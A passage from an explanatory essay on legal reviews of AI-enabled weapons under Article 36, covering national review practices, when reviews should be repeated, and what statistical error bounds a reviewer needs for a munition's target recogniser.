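Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 are known to conduct reviews. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Israel isn't a party either, but it supports legal reviews.

States that have published details of their practice give reviewers some useful powers. Australia's 2024 guide lets reviewers find a weapon generally lawful subject to "employment considerations", which could include a limit on terrain or traffic. The United Kingdom conducts its own review even when another country already uses the equipment. This matters for an error bound because the buyer's expected use may differ from the conditions in the seller's trials. The Netherlands and Switzerland hold that reviewers of a missile need to consider its targeting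 sensor as well. None of the national practices Buchan describes sets an acceptable error rate or a method for checking one.

Buchan says reviewers need to understand the training process and the test results, but don't have to be engineers. They can bring technical experts onto a review committee or consult them case by case, and may need help from the company that built the system. He puts a heavy burden on those experts to show that an AI weapon is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, he thinks the reviewer may have to restrict the weapon to defensive use, to stable environments or to direct human control, or reject it. A statistician is an obvious addition to the committee, because a lawyer can't be expected to notice that 300 trials run on ten afternoons may not be independent.

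Outsiders know very little about how these reviews work in practice, because states keep most of them secret. No published survey appears to cover whether reviewers see raw test data or only a summary, or how they treat confidence levels. The closest thing to one that Buchan cites is a 2023 expert meeting at the University of Queensland, where several participants said that users and their legal advisers needed to know the conditions for which a reviewer had approved a weapon. France has suggested that states exchange information on their procedures, which they could do without revealing any weapon's error rate.

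Lawyers also disagree about when to repeat a review. Buchan requires a new one only after a material change, and says that making an AI-enabled drone smaller and lighter to save fuel would not count. The United Kingdom's published policy is stricter and requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their lives, and Afina argues that systems based on machine learning need an iterative process. An error bound may stop holding after a change that leaves the legal conclusion intact. A lighter drone, for example, may fly higher or shake more in the wind, which will change the pictures its camera takes. The army should therefore repeat the tests after any change that could affect what the recogniser sees or how it responds, and call the lawyer back if the result is worse than the one she relied on.

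### What a usable bound contains

The file's single line is enough to show that the munition is probably not indiscriminate by nature in open terrain. It isn't enough for an approval with sensible conditions. For that, the reviewer needs at least the following:

- a definition of a wrongful engagement that includes protected and friendly armoured vehicles
- a separate error rate for each common type of harmless object, with the confidence level and the number of independent trials and errors behind it
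- the share of real targets that the munition recognises at the same threshold
- the software version, the threshold setting and whether soldiers can change either
- operating conditions that an officer can check before launch, including a maximum ratio of harmless objects to real targets
- the largest number of wrongful engagements that one shared fault could cause
- a list of the changes that make the figures invalid

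Supporting a separate error limit for each type of object takes more testing than supporting a single limit, but it is feasible. About 150 independent encounters without an error support a 2% limit for one type. To be 95% confident that the limit holds for lorries, buses, tractors and ambulances all at once, the testers need about 217 error-free encounters with each, or 868 altogether.

The entry in the file might read: "By day, in clear weather, over mapped desert, version 3 with its threshold locked attacks at most 2% of lorries, 2% of buses, 2% of tractors and 2% of ambulances (95% confidence that all four limits hold, based on 868 independent encounters with no errors). It recognises at least 80% of enemy armoured vehicles. Do not launch if there are more than ten harmless vehicles per enemy armoured vehicle, or more than four munitions already in the air. Retest after any change to the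 software, camera or flying height." The reviewer would still have to deal with bystanders separately, but she could copy most of this into the munition's operating rules.
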